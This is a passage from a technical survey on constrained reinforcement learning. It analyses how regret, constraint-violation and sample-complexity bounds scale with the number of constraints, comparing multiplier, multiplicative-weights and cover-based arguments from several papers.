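$$\sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i e_i, \qquad e_i = \sum_{k=1}^K (v_{k,i} - \tilde v_{k,i}),$$

the estimation error of each cost, weighted by the comparison prices. The algorithm's own prices $\lambda_k$ don't multiply any errors here, because optimism makes those errors favourable.

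Write $E = \sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4K}$ for the estimation term in the bounds of Efroni and colleagues. Up to logarithms and lower-order terms, it bounds the reward error and each $e_i$. They apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i e_i \le \|\lambda\|_2\,\|e\|_2 \le \|\lambda\|_2\,\sqrt m\,E .$$

A few lines later they choose a λ with the single nonzero entry ρ. For that vector the sum has one term and is at most ρE. More generally, pairing the norms the other way gives

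$$\sum_i \lambda_i e_i \le \|\lambda\|_1\,\|e\|_\infty \le \|\lambda\|_1\,E,$$

with no factor of m. The Cauchy-Schwarz step therefore accounts for the whole √m on the estimation term of OptDual-CMDP. It is a proof-level factor, since removing it requires no change to the algorithm. Carrying the tighter inequality through the rest of their proof changes the violation bound from

$$\left(1+\tfrac1\rho\right)\sqrt m\,E \qquad \text{to} \qquad \left(1+\tfrac1\rho\right)E + \sqrt{mH^2K},$$

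up to constants. The second term comes from the Euclidean price update and still grows as √m, but it starts from a much smaller base. In the earlier example with S = 20, $\mathcal N$ = 5, H = 10 and ρ = 1, the published bound at 1,000 constraints is about 63 times the linear-programming bound. The tighter one is about 2.3 times as large.

### What a box does to the policy update

OptPrimalDual-CMDP contains the same Cauchy-Schwarz step, but its largest factor of m has another source. If the weighted scores that drive its policy update lie between 0 and M, the regret of that update at each state and step is at most

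$$\frac{\ln A}{t} + \frac{t\,M^2K}{2}$$

for a step size t, or $M\sqrt{2K\ln A}$ with the best one. For a box with cap ρ, M is H(1 + mρ), and the regret over all H steps is then $H^2(1+m\rho)\sqrt{2K\ln A}$.

Limiting the sum of the dual variables to 2ρ reduces M to H(1 + 2ρ) for any number of constraints m. This removes m from the policy update even if the dual update stays Euclidean.

The Lagrange multipliers must be bounded when the policy changes gradually. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) points out that an unbounded set of multipliers would expose the policy learner to unbounded losses and therefore linear regret. Its method updates the multipliers by gradient steps within a box whose side grows as $K^{1/4}$, and its regret bound is of order $K^{3/4}$. The multipliers in that box can sum to $mK^{1/4}$. Limiting their sum to $K^{1/4}$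 would bound the losses without the factor of $m$.

### Putting the pieces together

Updating the multipliers in both multiplier methods with multiplicative weights on a scaled simplex of radius 2ρ removes the remaining polynomial factors. The table's multiplicative-weights rows and the row with the tighter proof are derived from the inequalities above and are not published theorems. All entries omit constants, logarithms other than ln m, and terms that don't grow with K.

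| Method | Regret | Maximum violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptDual-CMDP, published | $E + \rho H\sqrt{mK}$ | $(1+\tfrac1\rho)\sqrt m\,E$ |
| OptDual-CMDP, tighter proof | $E + \rho H\sqrt{mK}$ | $(1+\tfrac1\rho)E + H\sqrt{mK}$ |
| OptDual-CMDP with multiplicative weights | $E + \rho H\sqrt{K\ln m}$ | $(1+\tfrac1\rho)E + H\sqrt{K\ln m}$ |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP, published | $E + (1+m\rho)H^2\sqrt K$ | $(1+\tfrac1\rho)\sqrt m\,E + mH^2\sqrt K$ |
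| OptPrimalDual-CMDP with multiplicative weights | $E + (1+\rho)H^2\sqrt K + \rho H\sqrt{K\ln m}$ | $(1+\tfrac1\rho)(E + H^2\sqrt K) + H\sqrt{K\ln m}$ |

(The optimistic costs can fall below zero, which would widen the range of the excesses by a logarithmic factor. Raising negative estimates to zero avoids this and keeps them optimistic, since the true costs are never negative.)

In the running example with 1,000 constraints, the regret bound for the primal-dual method falls from 100 times the linear-programming bound to about 1.4 times. The new update is no harder to compute than the old one, because it needs only the running total of each constraint's excess.

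These are still bounds on weak regret and weak violation, and multipliers updated by multiplicative weights can oscillate just as those with Euclidean updates do. The derivation shows that a multiplier method can have a logarithmic dependence on m for the weak measures, so neither the problem nor the use of multipliers forces a polynomial dependence.

### Does the Euclidean update really get worse?

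The √m in the Euclidean rows could still be an artifact of the proof. In the one-house depot with idle constraints, a step size without m would have avoided the growth. We can test whether such a step size works in general by duplicating constraints.

Suppose one operator runs two depots, A and B. Each has ten drones and one house, with a limit of three units of noise. With the usual rewards, the best plan earns 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 a day at each depot. The operator knows all of this. Depot A's limit appears once in the problem and depot B's appears m times, which changes only the number of constraints.

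When the sum of the multipliers on a house's noise limit is below 1/2, the dual method sends all ten drones over the house and exceeds the limit by 7. When the sum is above 1/2, it sends none and falls 3 below the limit. At depot A, each unit of excess raises the sum by η. At depot B, it raises each of the m multipliers by η, so the sum changes m times as fast. The method uses the same step size at both depots.

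If η is at most 1/(2m), depot A's price rises too slowly. It rises by η per unit of excess, so the household incurs about 1/(2η) units of excess, which is at least m, before the price reaches 1/2. After that the price stays near 1/2, and the total excess never falls below m − 3.

If η is larger than 1/(2m), depot B's total price rises too far after one noisy day, reaching 7mη. Over the next three quiet days it falls to 4mη, then mη, then zero, where the projection discards the rest of the last reduction. The depot then repeats this four-day cycle, earning 10 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 25 each time when the best plan would earn 26, so it loses K/4 over K days.

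With K = 10,000 and m = 1,000, every constant step size gives either a violation of at least 997 units or a regret of about 2,000 or more, even after crediting the extra reward that depot A earns by exceeding its limit. With a single copy of depot B's limit, a step size of 1/6 keeps both violations to at most 10 units and the weak regret to at most zero.

Multiplicative weights copes much better with the same 1,001 constraints. With R = 2 and η = 0.05, following the update day by day gives this course:

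- Depot A is noisy for the first 12 days, and its total excess peaks at 84 units.
- Depot B stays quiet for the first 51 days, because its copies start with almost all of the weight.
- Both prices then hover around 1/2, and the regret settles at about 80.

The initial imbalance takes a time proportional to ln m to correct, and η doesn't have to shrink as m grows.

The polynomial dependence on m is therefore a property of the Euclidean update with a constant step size, not just of its analysis. In this example the growth is linear in m, which is consistent with the bound of order √(mK) because √(mK) is larger than m when there are fewer constraints than episodes. Using a separate step size for each constraint would fix this example, but the operator would have to know which constraints duplicate one another.

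### Multipliers held down by drift

Neither OptDual-CMDP nor Qiu and colleagues' algorithm caps its multipliers. Qiu and colleagues instead prove that large multipliers tend to shrink. Their argument covers losses that change arbitrarily between episodes, but its main idea is easier to see with fixed rewards, a known model and a Euclidean update.

The best policy for prices $\lambda_k$ scores at least as well as the safest policy, which earns at least $\zeta\|\lambda_k\|_1$ from its margins. It follows that

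$$\sum_i \lambda_{k,i}v_{k,i} \le H - \zeta\|\lambda_k\|_1,$$

and substituting this into the update gives

$$\|\lambda_{k+1}\|_2^2 \le \|\lambda_k\|_2^2 + 2\eta\left(H-\zeta\|\lambda_k\|_1\right) + \eta^2mH^2 .$$

Once the prices sum to more than $H/\zeta + \eta mH^2/(2\zeta)$, their Euclidean length falls. It can overshoot this level by at most one step, of length $\eta\sqrt m H$. Since the total excess of a constraint is at most its final multiplier divided by η, the violation is at most

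$$\frac{H}{\zeta\eta} + \frac{mH^2}{2\zeta} + \sqrt m\,H .$$

If the step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ and doesn't depend on m, the number of constraints, then m enters this bound only as an addition to the √K term. The regret bound doesn't improve in the same way, because it still contains $\eta mH^2K/2$, which is then of order m√K. The two depots show this imbalance, since a large step size keeps the violation small but loses reward.

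Qiu and colleagues multiply the main loss by $H\sqrt K$ and leave the multipliers unscaled, which is equivalent to a step size of $1/(H\sqrt K)$ in the usual units. They assume that the optimal multipliers for the average loss over any $\sqrt K$ consecutive episodes have Euclidean norm at most a constant $B$. Beyond a distance $\vartheta$ from these multipliers, the Lagrangian's minimum over policies (the counterpart of the maximum used with rewards) falls by at least $\sigma$ per unit of distance. This pulls the multipliers back and keeps them of order $\sqrt K$ with high probability.

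Their bound doesn't contain m because they assume that the cost sizes add up to at most 1, not because of drift. This assumption keeps the length of the excess vector bounded for any m. Dividing every cost by m to meet it rescales the violation, but it also divides the slack by m and multiplies the multipliers by m. With 100 constraints, a slack of 2 becomes 0.02 and a multiplier of 1/2 becomes 50. The constants B, ϑ and σ then change with m as well, so the assumption hides more dependence on m than the single factor in the final conversion.

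### Precedents with a logarithm

Bounds for bandit problems with budgets similarly went from m to log m. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, where the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms. In bandits with knapsacks, each choice also uses up some of m limited resources. Efroni and colleagues present their linear-programming algorithms as extensions of Agrawal and Devanur's earlier work on bandits with constraints, which uses optimistic estimates in the same way.

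LagrangeBwK, an algorithm that Immorlica and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (2018), is a counterpart to the multiplier methods. It uses a repeated zero-sum game in which one player picks arms and the other picks resources. According to *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022), Immorlica and colleagues achieve a competitive ratio of order m log T over T rounds when an adversary chooses the rewards and costs. Kesselheim and Singla refined the analysis in 2020 and improved the ratio to log m · log T.

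A competitive ratio is the ratio of the benchmark's total reward to the learner's, whereas regret is the difference between them, so the knapsack results don't transfer directly to CMDPs. They do show that a linear dependence on the number of constraints can be reduced to a logarithmic one in a closely related game.

*Efficiently Solving MDPs with Stochastic Mirror Descent* (Jin and Sidford, 2020) is a closer precedent. It uses multiplicative weights for the dual variables in a constrained MDP with long-run average rewards and a simulator. The task is only to find a policy for which each of m average rewards reaches a threshold of 1, up to an error of ε. Because there is no main reward to balance against the constraints, only the relative sizes of the dual variables matter, and their optimal values sum to 1. The algorithm allows a sum of up to 2, the same doubling as in the conversion from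 dual regret to violation.

It updates three sets of variables together: the prices, the occupancy measure, and a value for each state. The prices and the occupancy measure follow multiplicative updates, and the state values follow Euclidean steps. The distance term for the prices is of order log m. The number of samples is at most of order

$$\frac{\left(t_{\text{mix}}^2\,SA + m\right)D^2\,\log(mSA)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

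where D is the largest single payoff and $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the starting state stops mattering. Outside the logarithm, m is added to the number of state-action pairs and doesn't multiply it. With 100 pairs and a mixing time of 10, it is the smaller term up to 10,000 constraints.

Even the added m term results from a computational choice. To update the Lagrange multipliers, Jin and Sidford draw one state-action pair and one constraint at random, then multiply that constraint's payoff by m so that the estimate is correct on average. This raises the estimate's mean square to about 2mD², and the number of iterations grows with it.

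The algorithm already has access to the payoffs of every constraint, so it could instead read all m of them for the sampled pair. Each entry of the estimate would then be at most D + 1 in size. With this change, the original proof gives a sample bound without the added m, leaving only the logarithm, but each iteration takes m operations instead of one.

Neither Jin and Sidford nor Efroni and colleagues ran experiments, so they did not measure how regret or violation changes when only m varies.

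## Why do sample-complexity bounds range from logarithmic to cubic?

Rates vary most in work on learners that have a simulator. The learner can query any state and action, and the simulator returns a next state drawn from the true transition probabilities, so no exploration is needed. The learner queries each of the SA state-action pairs N times, and the bounds count total queries. These problems discount future rewards by a factor γ, and H stands for 1/(1−γ).

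Up to logarithms other than log m, the bounds are as follows:

| Result | Constraints | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | 1 | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^5/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | m | $S^2AH^3\log m/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
| Bai and colleagues | m | $m\,SAH^6/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $m\,SAH^6/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
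| Buckley and colleagues | m | $m\,SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $m^3SAH^5/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

The second and third rows follow Buckley and colleagues' comparison table. The third row is for *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation*, which scales its values between 0 and 1. Vaswani and colleagues convert that paper's relaxed bound to the usual units with H⁴ instead of H⁶.

No bound in the table is smallest in every case. Under relaxed feasibility, the bound that is logarithmic in the number of constraints m has an extra factor of S, the number of states. Ignoring constants and other logarithms, it is larger than the linear bound until m reaches S·ln m, which is about 90 constraints for 20 states and about 9,100 for 1,000 states. Buckley and colleagues argue that most applications have far fewer constraints than states because people usually design the constraints by hand. The logarithmic bound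 also holds only for small errors. With 20 states and H = 10, it requires ε below about 0.14, while the other bounds allow any ε up to 10.

Under strict feasibility, m³H⁵ is smaller than mH⁶ only while m² is below H. For H = 10 that means at most three constraints.

### The grid behind the linear factor

Buckley and colleagues, like Vaswani and colleagues, have the learner estimate the transition probabilities from its N samples of each state-action pair and add a small random amount, between 0 and ω, to every reward. The learner then runs the dual method inside the estimated model, rounds each multiplier to a grid of G values after every update, and returns the mixture of all the policies.

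The proof must establish that the estimated model accurately predicts the reward and costs of these policies. A union bound over the m costs is enough for a policy fixed before the data arrive, such as the true optimum. With S = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the required N rises from 8.6 for one constraint to 13.2 for a hundred.

The policies in the mixture depend on the data, so they need a further argument. It works when the best action in every state of the estimated model beats the second best by some gap ι. Small changes in the estimated probabilities then leave the policy unchanged, and the proof can treat it as one of a finite list of policies that don't depend on the samples in question. The random additions to the rewards make ties unlikely. But the gap has to hold for every weighted reward that the algorithm might use, and with m multipliers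 there are $G^m$ of them. The union bound gives a gap of

$$\iota = \frac{\omega\,\delta}{30\,H\,G^m\,SA^2}.$$

The required N is proportional to a logarithm that includes ln(1/ι), and therefore m ln G. With the sizes above and ε = 1, Buckley and colleagues' formula for relaxed feasibility gives a logarithm of about 55 for one constraint, 208 for ten and 1,930 for a hundred. A hundred constraints therefore require about 35 times as many samples as one.

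Vaswani and colleagues remark that having several constraints would multiply their relaxed bound only by the logarithm of the number of constraints. This is right for the samples needed to estimate unknown rewards and costs, which the remark is about, but it leaves out the grid, which adds only ln G for a single constraint.

Under relaxed feasibility, the sample bound does not depend on the slack ζ because the learner can loosen the limits before it plans, here by 3ε/8. Every policy that satisfies the true limits then satisfies the loosened ones with a margin, so the optimal multipliers sum to at most a constant times H/ε, however small ζ is. The multipliers can be large, but their size affects only the number of grid values, which enters the sample bound logarithmically.

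Buckley and colleagues describe the rounding, the random additions and the cap on the multipliers as technicalities that help with the proof. The linear factor is therefore not evidence that the dual method itself needs more data as the number of constraints grows.

### Where the other two factors come from

Under strict feasibility the learner does the opposite and tightens every limit by a small amount Δ. If it estimates every cost to within Δ, a policy that satisfies the tightened limits in the model also satisfies the true limits. The estimation error is of order $\sqrt{CH^3/N}$, where C is the logarithm that contains m ln G, so the learner needs

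$$N \approx \frac{C\,H^3}{\Delta^2}.$$

A larger Δ saves samples, but it costs reward. The true optimum may appear to exceed a limit by Δ in the estimated model, so the proof compares limits loosened by Δ with limits tightened by Δ. If λ* holds the optimal multipliers of the tightened problem, the difference in optimal reward is at most

$$2\Delta\sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i^* .$$

For a single constraint, Vaswani and colleagues bound the multiplier by a constant times H/ζ and set Δ = εζ/(40H). Substituting this Δ into the formula for N gives H³ · H²/(ζ²ε²), which is why the strict bound contains H⁵ and 1/ζ².

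Buckley and colleagues' formula for the loss, 2mΔ times the smallest multiplier, can't be right in general. In the one-house depot, the optimal multiplier is 1/2. Adding an idle constraint makes the smallest multiplier 0, so the formula implies that tightening loses no reward. But lowering the house's limit from 2 + Δ to 2 − Δ moves 2Δ flights to the fields on average, which loses Δ in reward.

The error does no harm to the final theorem, because the next step replaces the smallest multiplier with an upper bound on the largest, and m times the largest is at least the sum. But the loss is now m times as large as in the one-constraint proof, so the proof needs a tightening of

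$$\Delta = \frac{\varepsilon\,\zeta}{40\,m\,H}.$$

Since N grows as 1/Δ², this adds a factor of m². Together with the m from the grid it gives m³. (The theorem in the main text prints a tightening without m, but the proof in the appendix uses this one.)

The paper's discussion instead attributes the extra m² to the logarithm from the union bound, which it says is squared in the appendix, but C appears there only once and to the first power. The true optimum and the safest policy provide a second check. They don't depend on the data and need no grid, yet the appendix still requires a number of samples proportional to m² log m for them, and that m² can only come from Δ.

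The ℓ1 norm removes both of these factors. The lemma that bounds the largest multiplier first proves that the sum of all the multipliers is at most 2(1+ω)H/ζ, and only then drops to the largest one. Keeping the sum limits the reward loss to

$$2\Delta \cdot \frac{2(1+\omega)H}{\zeta} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{5} \qquad \text{for } \Delta = \frac{\varepsilon\,\zeta}{40\,H},$$

which is the share of the error that the proof allows for this step. The tightening is then the same for any number of constraints, and the strict bound becomes

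$$\frac{m\,SAH^5}{\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 100 constraints, the polynomial factor falls from 1,000,000 to 100. The repaired bound has the same power of m as Bai and colleagues' bound and one fewer factor of H. The number of iterations also falls, from order m⁴ to order m². The extra factor of m² in the original sample-complexity bound therefore comes from the proof, although removing it changes one setting of the algorithm, the size of the tightening.

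Restricting the grid to vectors whose entries sum to at most the cap (a bound on the ℓ1 norm) discards most of its points but doesn't remove the last factor of m. With the sizes used above and a hundred constraints, the logarithm of the number of points falls only from 1,885 to about 1,520. The spacing is so fine that this logarithm is still roughly proportional to m.

### A cover that grows with log m

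A coarser set of weights can be enough, because the weights affect the planner only through the weighted reward. Two very different weight vectors can produce nearly the same reward at every state and action, and the proof then needs only one of them.

Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, uses this idea for a related problem without constraints. The learner knows m reward functions with values between 0 and 1. It collects one set of samples from a simulator, and must then be able to return a policy within ε of the optimum for every weighted average of the rewards, from every starting state. A user may choose the weights after seeing the data. The grid argument gives a bound of $m\,SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ for this task, and Wang reduces it to

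$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{S,\ \log(em)\}$$

up to logarithms of S, A, H and 1/ε. A lower bound of the same form matches it.

To build the cover, fix a target reward $r_w = \sum_i w_i r_i$, where the weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. Draw k of the m rewards at random, choosing reward i with probability $w_i$ each time, and average them. At any one state and action the average has mean $r_w(s,a)$, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of an error above η by $2e^{-2k\eta^2}$. The probability of such an error anywhere is at most $2SA\,e^{-2k\eta^2}$, which is at most 1/2 once

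$$k \ge \frac{\ln(4SA)}{2\eta^2}.$$

Since a random draw succeeds at least half the time, some list of k rewards has an average within η of the target everywhere. There are at most $m^k$ such lists, so the logarithm of the cover's size is at most k ln m, where k doesn't depend on m.

With 20 states and 5 actions, k is 300 for η = 0.1, so any weighted average of a million rewards is within 0.1 of a plain average of 300 of them, with repeats allowed. For m up to roughly 600 rewards, a volume argument gives a smaller set of weight vectors with the same accuracy. The logarithm of its size is about 3m, which is less than the cover's 300 ln m.

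The final accuracy must be much finer than 0.1. Changing a reward by η changes its discounted total by up to Hη, so η must be of order ε/H, which makes k of order H²/ε². A single union bound over this cover would multiply the sample bound by a factor of order H²/ε², giving a rate of H⁵/ε⁴.

Wang avoids the loss by chaining. For each target reward, take a sequence of approximations $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_J$, where $q_0$ is zero, $q_j$ is within $\eta_j = 2^{-j}$ of the target, and the last one is the target's own entry in the finest cover. The optimal value for $q_J$ is the sum of the increments between neighbouring approximations:

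$$V_{q_J} = \sum_{j=1}^J \left(V_{q_j} - V_{q_{j-1}}\right).$$

A fine level has many more pairs of neighbours, so its union bound costs more. But the two rewards in a pair are also closer together, so the increment varies less from sample to sample. The logarithm at level j is of order $\eta_j^{-2}\ln(SA)\ln(em)$, and the standard deviations along a trajectory add up to at most about $H^{3/2}\eta_j$. The estimation error is the product of this total and the square root of the logarithm over n, the number of samples per pair:

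$$H^{3/2}\eta_j \cdot \sqrt{\frac{\ln(SA)\ln(em)}{\eta_j^2\,n}} = H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(SA)\ln(em)}{n}}.$$

The $\eta_j$ cancels, so every level contributes the same error. For H = 10 and ε = 1 there are only eight levels, and the rate remains H³/ε².

An increment can be as large as $H\eta_j$ at each of about H steps, which would suggest a total of $H^2\eta_j$. In an ordinary MDP, the exponent improves from 2 to 3/2 because the variances at successive steps add up to the variance of the whole discounted reward. Here the argument has to cover the difference between two optimal values, under a policy that is optimal for only one of the two rewards. Wang proves a version that needs only an upper bound on how much this difference changes from one step to the next, which follows from the optimality of the values.

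The S in the minimum comes from a separate procedure, which plans directly for the requested reward and has a guarantee that holds for every reward function at once. The learner uses whichever procedure needs fewer samples, and the constants strongly affect which one that is. With S = 20, A = 5, H = 10, ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and 100 rewards, the theorem for the cover requires about 9 trillion samples per pair, while the theorem for all rewards requires about 4 billion. The logarithmic rate describes how the requirement grows, but the cover would need fewer samples only if the number of states were enormous.

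### From weighted rewards to separate limits

The dual method for a CMDP also plans for weighted rewards, so the cover might remove the last factor of m. The weights have the form the cover requires, because replacing each cost $c_i$ with the reward $1-c_i$ changes the Lagrangian by the same amount for every policy, and dividing by $1+\sum_i\lambda_i$ then turns it into a weighted average of m + 1 rewards.

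But a CMDP learner must also estimate each cost separately to update the multipliers and check the limits. Wang's theorem gives a guarantee only for the weighted total. Suppose a policy exposes two households to 3 units and 1 unit of noise, and the estimated model predicts 2 units for each. With equal weights, the actual and predicted totals are both 4, so the policy can be optimal for the weighted reward and still exceed the first household's limit.

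Chaining doesn't obviously extend to the separate costs. It works because a small change in the reward changes the optimal value only slightly, but the same change can make the cost of an optimal policy jump. In the one-house depot, raising the multiplier from 0.49 to 0.51 hardly changes the optimal value but cuts the household's noise from 10 units to 0.

One way around this is to measure the costs with new samples. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) does this for a learner that has no simulator and collects its data in episodes. The learner first explores without using any reward. It then repeatedly computes a near-optimal policy for the current constraint weights, runs that policy for one new episode, and uses the observed costs to update the weights. A single episode gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over many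 updates.

Combining this step with Wang's theorem appears to give a strict-feasibility bound that is logarithmic in m. Neither paper combines the two, so the following is a derivation. The algorithm tightens every limit by Δ = εζ/(4H) and updates the prices by multiplicative weights, keeping their total at most R = 4H/ζ. After each update, it uses the stored data to find a policy for the new prices, then simulates one fresh run of that policy.

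- If each policy is within ε₀ of the optimum for its weighted average, it is within (1+R)ε₀ of the optimum for the Lagrangian.
- After T runs, the price updates and the noise add an average error of order $RH\sqrt{\ln m/T}$.
- Suppose the two errors together are at most ε/4. The optimal multipliers of the tightened problem sum to less than R/2, so the mixture exceeds the tightened limits by at most (ε/4)/(R/2) = εζ/(8H). This is less than Δ, so it breaks none of the true limits.
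- Tightening the limits costs at most HΔ/ζ = ε/4 in reward, which brings the total loss to at most ε/2.

The required ε₀ is of order εζ/H. Putting that into Wang's bound gives

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{S,\ \log(em)\}.$$

The fresh runs add a term of order $H^5\ln m/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$, which is smaller because it has no factor of SA. The resulting bound is the one-constraint strict rate of Vaswani and colleagues multiplied by the smaller of S and log(em). Like their algorithm, this one needs an estimate of ζ.

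Bounding the sum of the Lagrange multipliers is essential here. If each multiplier were instead bounded separately by R, ε₀ would have to be about m times smaller.

The same approach doesn't give the $SAH^3\log m/\varepsilon^2$ bound for relaxed feasibility that Buckley and colleagues name as a goal for future work on their method. The weighted reward has to be accurate to ε/(1+R) even when each cost only has to be accurate to ε, and this adds the extra factor of H²/ζ². A proof would probably have to control each cost directly rather than through the weighted sum.

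### Convex constraints and the choice of norm

Miryoosefi and Jin allow more general constraints, in which the policy has to bring the vector of m expected totals into a given convex set. Separate limits on each cost are the special case in which the set is a box open on one side. In a related task, approachability, the learner only has to find the policy whose vector comes as close as possible to the set. To solve the constrained problem with an approachability algorithm, one adds the reward to the vector and searches for the highest reward level that the learner can reach. The search adds only logarithmic factors and a small number of episodes.

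For general convex constraints, their comparison table lists these numbers of episodes:

| Result | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Brantley and colleagues | $m^2\,S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Yu and colleagues | $\min\{m,S\}\,SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Miryoosefi and Jin | $\min\{m,S\}\,SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ |

Each episode has H steps, so these powers of H aren't comparable with those for a simulator. The m in the last row comes from covering all possible price directions, which is the grid argument again. The S is the alternative factor, which comes from a guarantee that holds for all rewards at once.

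These rates use Euclidean distance to the convex set and assume that the cost vector at each step has length at most 1. Brantley et al. and Yu et al. originally used other norms. According to Miryoosefi and Jin, converting those results to the Euclidean norm would give rates no better than those in the table.

Assuming that the cost vector has length at most 1 is harmless in some problems but not in others. If each drone flies over one house and disturbs only that household, the noise vector has length 1 however many houses there are. If the wind carries the noise to all m houses at full strength, the length is √m. Dividing all the costs by √m makes the assumption hold, but it also divides the permitted error by √m, so the number of episodes grows by a factor of m. For m up to S, Miryoosefi and Jin's bound then grows as m² in the original units.

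In return, the learner gets a stronger guarantee than relaxed feasibility. If a policy exceeds all m limits equally, bounding the distance by ε keeps each violation to at most ε/√m.

The norm also determines which cover will work. The dual vectors for Euclidean distance fill a Euclidean ball, so their entries can sum to √m. Wang's averages would then have to be √m times as accurate, which takes m times as many draws, and the bound would no longer be logarithmic in m. The dual vectors for the largest violation lie in an ℓ1 ball, where the averages work for any m. A guarantee for the worst constraint is therefore better suited to a logarithmic bound than a guarantee in Euclidean distance.

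### The near-optimal bounds of 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers extend the one-constraint rates of Vaswani and colleagues to harder settings. The ones discussed here all treat a single constraint, so their rates don't show how sample complexity depends on m.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* uses ordinary episodes instead of a simulator. Its strict bound is $SAH^5/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$ episodes, and it leaves multiple constraints to future research. The algorithm rounds its one multiplier to a grid so that a union bound can cover every value. With m multipliers, a direct extension would therefore have to cover $G^m$ grid points, as in the simulator proof.

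Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, drop the discounting and consider the long-run average reward. Two other quantities take the place of the horizon. One is the bias span D, which measures how much the starting state can affect the total reward, and the other is the transient time B, the expected time before the learner reaches the states it will keep returning to. The bounds are

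$$\frac{SA(B+D)}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{(relaxed)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{SA(B+D)}{\zeta^2\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{(strict)}.$$

One step of the proof is close to what a relaxed bound with log m would need. For every multiplier on the grid, it bounds the error in both the reward and the cost of the policy that is optimal for the corresponding weighted sum of reward and cost. The grid adds only a logarithm when there is one multiplier. Getting log m with m multipliers would require proving the same statement over a smaller cover without worsening the dependence on ε.

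*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) gives a strict bound of $d^2H^6/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$ for a problem with one constraint. Here $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action, whereas Buckley and colleagues use $d$ for the number of constraints. For problems with a finite table of states and actions, the same method recovers both rates of Vaswani and colleagues.

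Their algorithm treats planning and cost evaluation as separate subroutines, each with its own error bound. This separation would suit a problem with many constraints. The planner would still solve one weighted problem per iteration, and the evaluator would estimate m costs for the resulting policy. If the evaluator used fresh samples for each policy, a union bound over the m costs would make its part of the bound grow only logarithmically with m. The planner's guarantee would still have to hold for every set of weights the algorithm might choose.

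## Does forbidding cancellation or any violation make the dependence worse?

Stronger safety guarantees don't require a polynomial dependence on the number of constraints, m. OptCMDP, the linear-programming algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, has a bound on strong violation in which m appears only inside a logarithm. The published strong guarantees for multiplier methods contain powers of m between √m and m³, which must therefore come from the algorithms or their proofs.

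### Prices that respond at once

Multiplier methods oscillate because their multipliers lag behind the policy. CPD-PO, an algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, removes the lag. After each episode, it makes optimistic estimates of all m costs of the policy it has just played. It sets a constraint's multiplier to (H+1)/ζ if the estimate exceeds the limit, and to zero otherwise. A policy-optimisation method designed for changing losses then improves the policy for the new multipliers. CPD-PO needs ζ as an input.

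Suppose the estimates are exact. A policy whose worst violation is v > 0 can earn at most Hv/ζ more than $V_r^*$, because the optimal multipliers sum to at most H/ζ. The penalty for that violation is (H+1)v/ζ, so the policy's weighted score stays below $V_r^*$. A policy within the limits has no penalty and can earn at most $V_r^*$. Therefore, no episode can score above $V_r^*$ and cancel the losses of another.

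With S states at each of H steps, and ignoring logarithms and terms that don't grow with K, the bounds are

$$\text{strong regret} \le \frac{m\,SH^4\sqrt{AK}}{\zeta}, \qquad \text{strong violation} \le m\,SH^4\sqrt{AK}.$$

The factor of m appears because all m multipliers can equal (H+1)/ζ at once. The weighted loss then has a range of about 2m(H+1)/ζ per step, and the policy learner's regret is proportional to that range. The proof also multiplies the cost estimation errors by the sum of the multipliers, which can reach m(H+1)/ζ.

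This factor affects the algorithm as well as the proof, because the policy learner divides its losses by their range. In the one-house depot, with a limit of two units and a slack of 2, the multiplier is 5.5. On a day when the depot breaks the limit, a direct flight scores 5 less than a field flight. The range is 11 with one constraint and 1,100 with 99 idle constraints added. The rescaled difference between the routes is therefore 0.45 in the first case and 0.0045 in the second, so at the same step size the policy moves towards the fields a hundred times more slowly with the idle constraints.

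Limiting the sum of the multipliers removes the factor. Let $v_k$ be the largest excess over any limit in episode k, or zero if there is none. The modified algorithm puts the whole price, (H+1)/ζ, on the constraint with that excess and leaves the other multipliers at zero. The optimal policy still scores at least $V_r^*$ under any prices, so if B bounds the policy learner's regret,

$$\sum_{k=1}^K \Big(V_r^* - V_r^{\pi_k} + \frac{H+1}{\zeta}\,v_k\Big) \le B.$$

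Every term in this sum is at least $v_k/\zeta$ and at least $[V_r^*-V_r^{\pi_k}]_+$. The strong regret is therefore at most $B$, and the largest violations in each episode add up to at most $\zeta B$. The loss range no longer depends on $m$, so $B$ is of order $SH^4\sqrt{AK}/\zeta$. When the costs are estimated, their errors are scaled by a single multiplier, so the only remaining dependence on $m$ is the logarithm from the union bound.

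A lemma in the appendix of Stradi and colleagues' paper gives the main result this variant needs, strong duality for multipliers that sum to at most H/ζ, though the paper doesn't state the variant itself. The variant in effect replaces the m limits with the single constraint $\max_i (V_{c_i}^\pi - \alpha_i) \le 0$, whose slack is exactly ζ.

### Damping the oscillation

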